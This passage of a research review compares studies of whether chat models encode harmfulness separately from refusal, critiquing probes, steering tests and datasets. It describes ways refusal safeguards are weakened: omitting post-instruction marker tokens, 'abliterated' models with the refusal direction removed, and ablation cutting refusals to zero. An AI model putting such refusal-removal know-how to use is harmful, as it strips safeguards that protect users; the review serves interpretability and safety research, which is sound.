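In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a direction in a model's activations represents harmfulness or only makes the model refuse. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In these models, a few marker tokens after the user's instruction signal that the reply should begin. Leaving out these tokens cut Llama 3's refusals of harmful instructions from 96% to 59%, which suggests that the decision to refuse depends partly on the activations at them.

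Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the last token of the instruction with the last marker. At each position they averaged the activations of harmful instructions that the model refused, and of harmless ones that it accepted. They then took the cases where harmfulness and refusal disagree and calculated which average each activation **h** was closer to:

s = cos(**h**, harmful and refused) − cos(**h**, harmless and accepted)

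At the last instruction token, activations for harmful instructions that the model accepted were mostly closer to the harmful average, and activations for harmless instructions that it refused were mostly closer to the harmless average. At the last marker, activations instead grouped by whether the model refused.

This is good evidence that a harmfulness probe need not be a refusal probe. It is less clear that the probe ignores wording. The harmless instructions that the models refused came from XSTest, so many contained alarming words, yet they still fell on the harmless side. But Zhao and colleagues had used other XSTest prompts to compute the harmless average, and many of the harmful test cases came from the same datasets as the harmful average. Similarities of style within each dataset could have helped place the prompts on the correct side.

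To test causation, they followed each instruction with a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical word in a refusal. Adding a direction that only makes the model refuse should therefore not change the answer, while adding one that makes the instruction seem harmful should change it to "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer, and adding the refusal direction mostly didn't. With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

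The test is well designed because the two explanations predict different words, but it has some limits. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, whereas they added the refusal direction to every token because it otherwise had almost no effect. They compared the two directions with each other and not with random ones. A direction that represented alarming vocabulary could also lead the model to answer "Certainly", so the test can't show that the harmfulness direction is independent of wording.

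Their own results show that harmfulness directions depend partly on the type of harm. They tried to make instructions involving hate, harassment or violence seem harmless by subtracting a harmfulness direction. The model answered "No" every time when the direction came from the same category, but only 32% of the time when it came from political campaigning.

A detector based on the harmfulness averages also performed poorly on new data. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught only 34% and 32% of unsafe prompts. The Llama 2 version caught 73%, but it also wrongly flagged 65% of the safe ones. On another dataset, the Qwen2 version recognised 21.5% of sexual content. After Zhao and colleagues added about 50 such examples to the harmful average, it recognised 94.1%, so the activations contained useful information that the original direction had missed.

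### Different directions from the same labels

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) supports the view that models represent harmful intent separately from refusal. It tested 12 small models, including four "abliterated" versions from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well in these four as in the ordinary chat versions, with AUROCs within 0.003 of each other. The average AUROC across all 12 models was 0.982.

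Despite its title, Llorente-Saguer's paper provides weaker evidence about intent. The harmful training prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, and final punctuation alone originally separated the two sources with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from every prompt, but other differences of style remained. The probes also separated harmful prompts from XSTest's safe ones, with average AUROCs of at least 0.975. However, those harmful prompts came from other datasets and are mostly commands, while XSTest consists mostly of questions. XSTest's own unsafe prompts would have been a better match.

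Llorente-Saguer read activations from the same layer in two ways, using either the last token's activations or the highest value of each activation across the prompt's tokens. With the same labels, the two methods gave directions about 73° apart (a cosine of 0.29). Removing one direction hardly affected detection with the other method. A large angle between two directions therefore doesn't show that they represent different concepts. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2, but they took the two directions from different tokens, so this angle is much weaker evidence than the results of their question about harm.

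*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) avoids this problem by taking directions for refusal and moral judgement from the same token. In OLMo-3 7B, their cosine was 0.10, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as active separation. But two unrelated directions might easily give this value, because activations at this token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions. In such a small space, unrelated directions often have much larger cosines, and 5% of those in the study's own comparison exceeded 0.41.

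Two interventions provide better evidence. Removing the refusal direction cut OLMo's refusals from 25% to zero but left its moral judgements almost unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a broader set of moral directions. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside that set, so the harm direction accounts for only part of the decision. In Llama, refusal depended on broader moral content.

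### Which requirements the studies meet

The studies differ in how far they test the two requirements for a probe of intent:

| Study | Same intent, new wording | New intent, same vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon, stated intent | Met for held-out openings | Not tested |
| Kwon, hinted intent | Partly met across tones | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Partly met, but weak on outside datasets | Partly tested with alarming but harmless prompts |
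| Llorente-Saguer | Met for new datasets of harmful commands | Not tested with matched prompts |
| Choo and colleagues | Partly met when cues mislead | Not tested |

Only Kwon's rows are about what a sender wants. The harmfulness studies are about whether a request is dangerous, and Choo and colleagues study what a query requires.

Experiments that vary alarming words independently of harmfulness provide further evidence. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that removing such words from harmful prompts left a harm probe's score at about 0.98 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The probes that Tsatsos trained on XSTest come closest to meeting the second requirement, because XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts share their alarming words, but these probes did worse on OR-Bench.

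Kwon's study makes it plausible that models represent what a sender wants, at least when the sender states it. The main doubts are the 16 openings, the missing embedding baseline and the uneven transfer across tones. One person designed the study and wrote all the messages, and the largest model probed had 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Kwon has released the code and messages, so other researchers could add the baseline without repeating the whole study.

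They could test the second requirement by writing openings such as "I want praise, not criticism" and "I want criticism, not praise". The two contain the same words, so a classifier that ignores word order would score 50%. A probe could still succeed by assuming that the sender wants whatever is mentioned first, so the test set would also need other patterns, such as "I don't want praise, I want criticism". It could also include messages that mention somebody else's wishes, such as "My brother wants you to list the flaws, but I'd just like you to enjoy it." A probe that detects the sender's intent should classify that message as a wish for praise.
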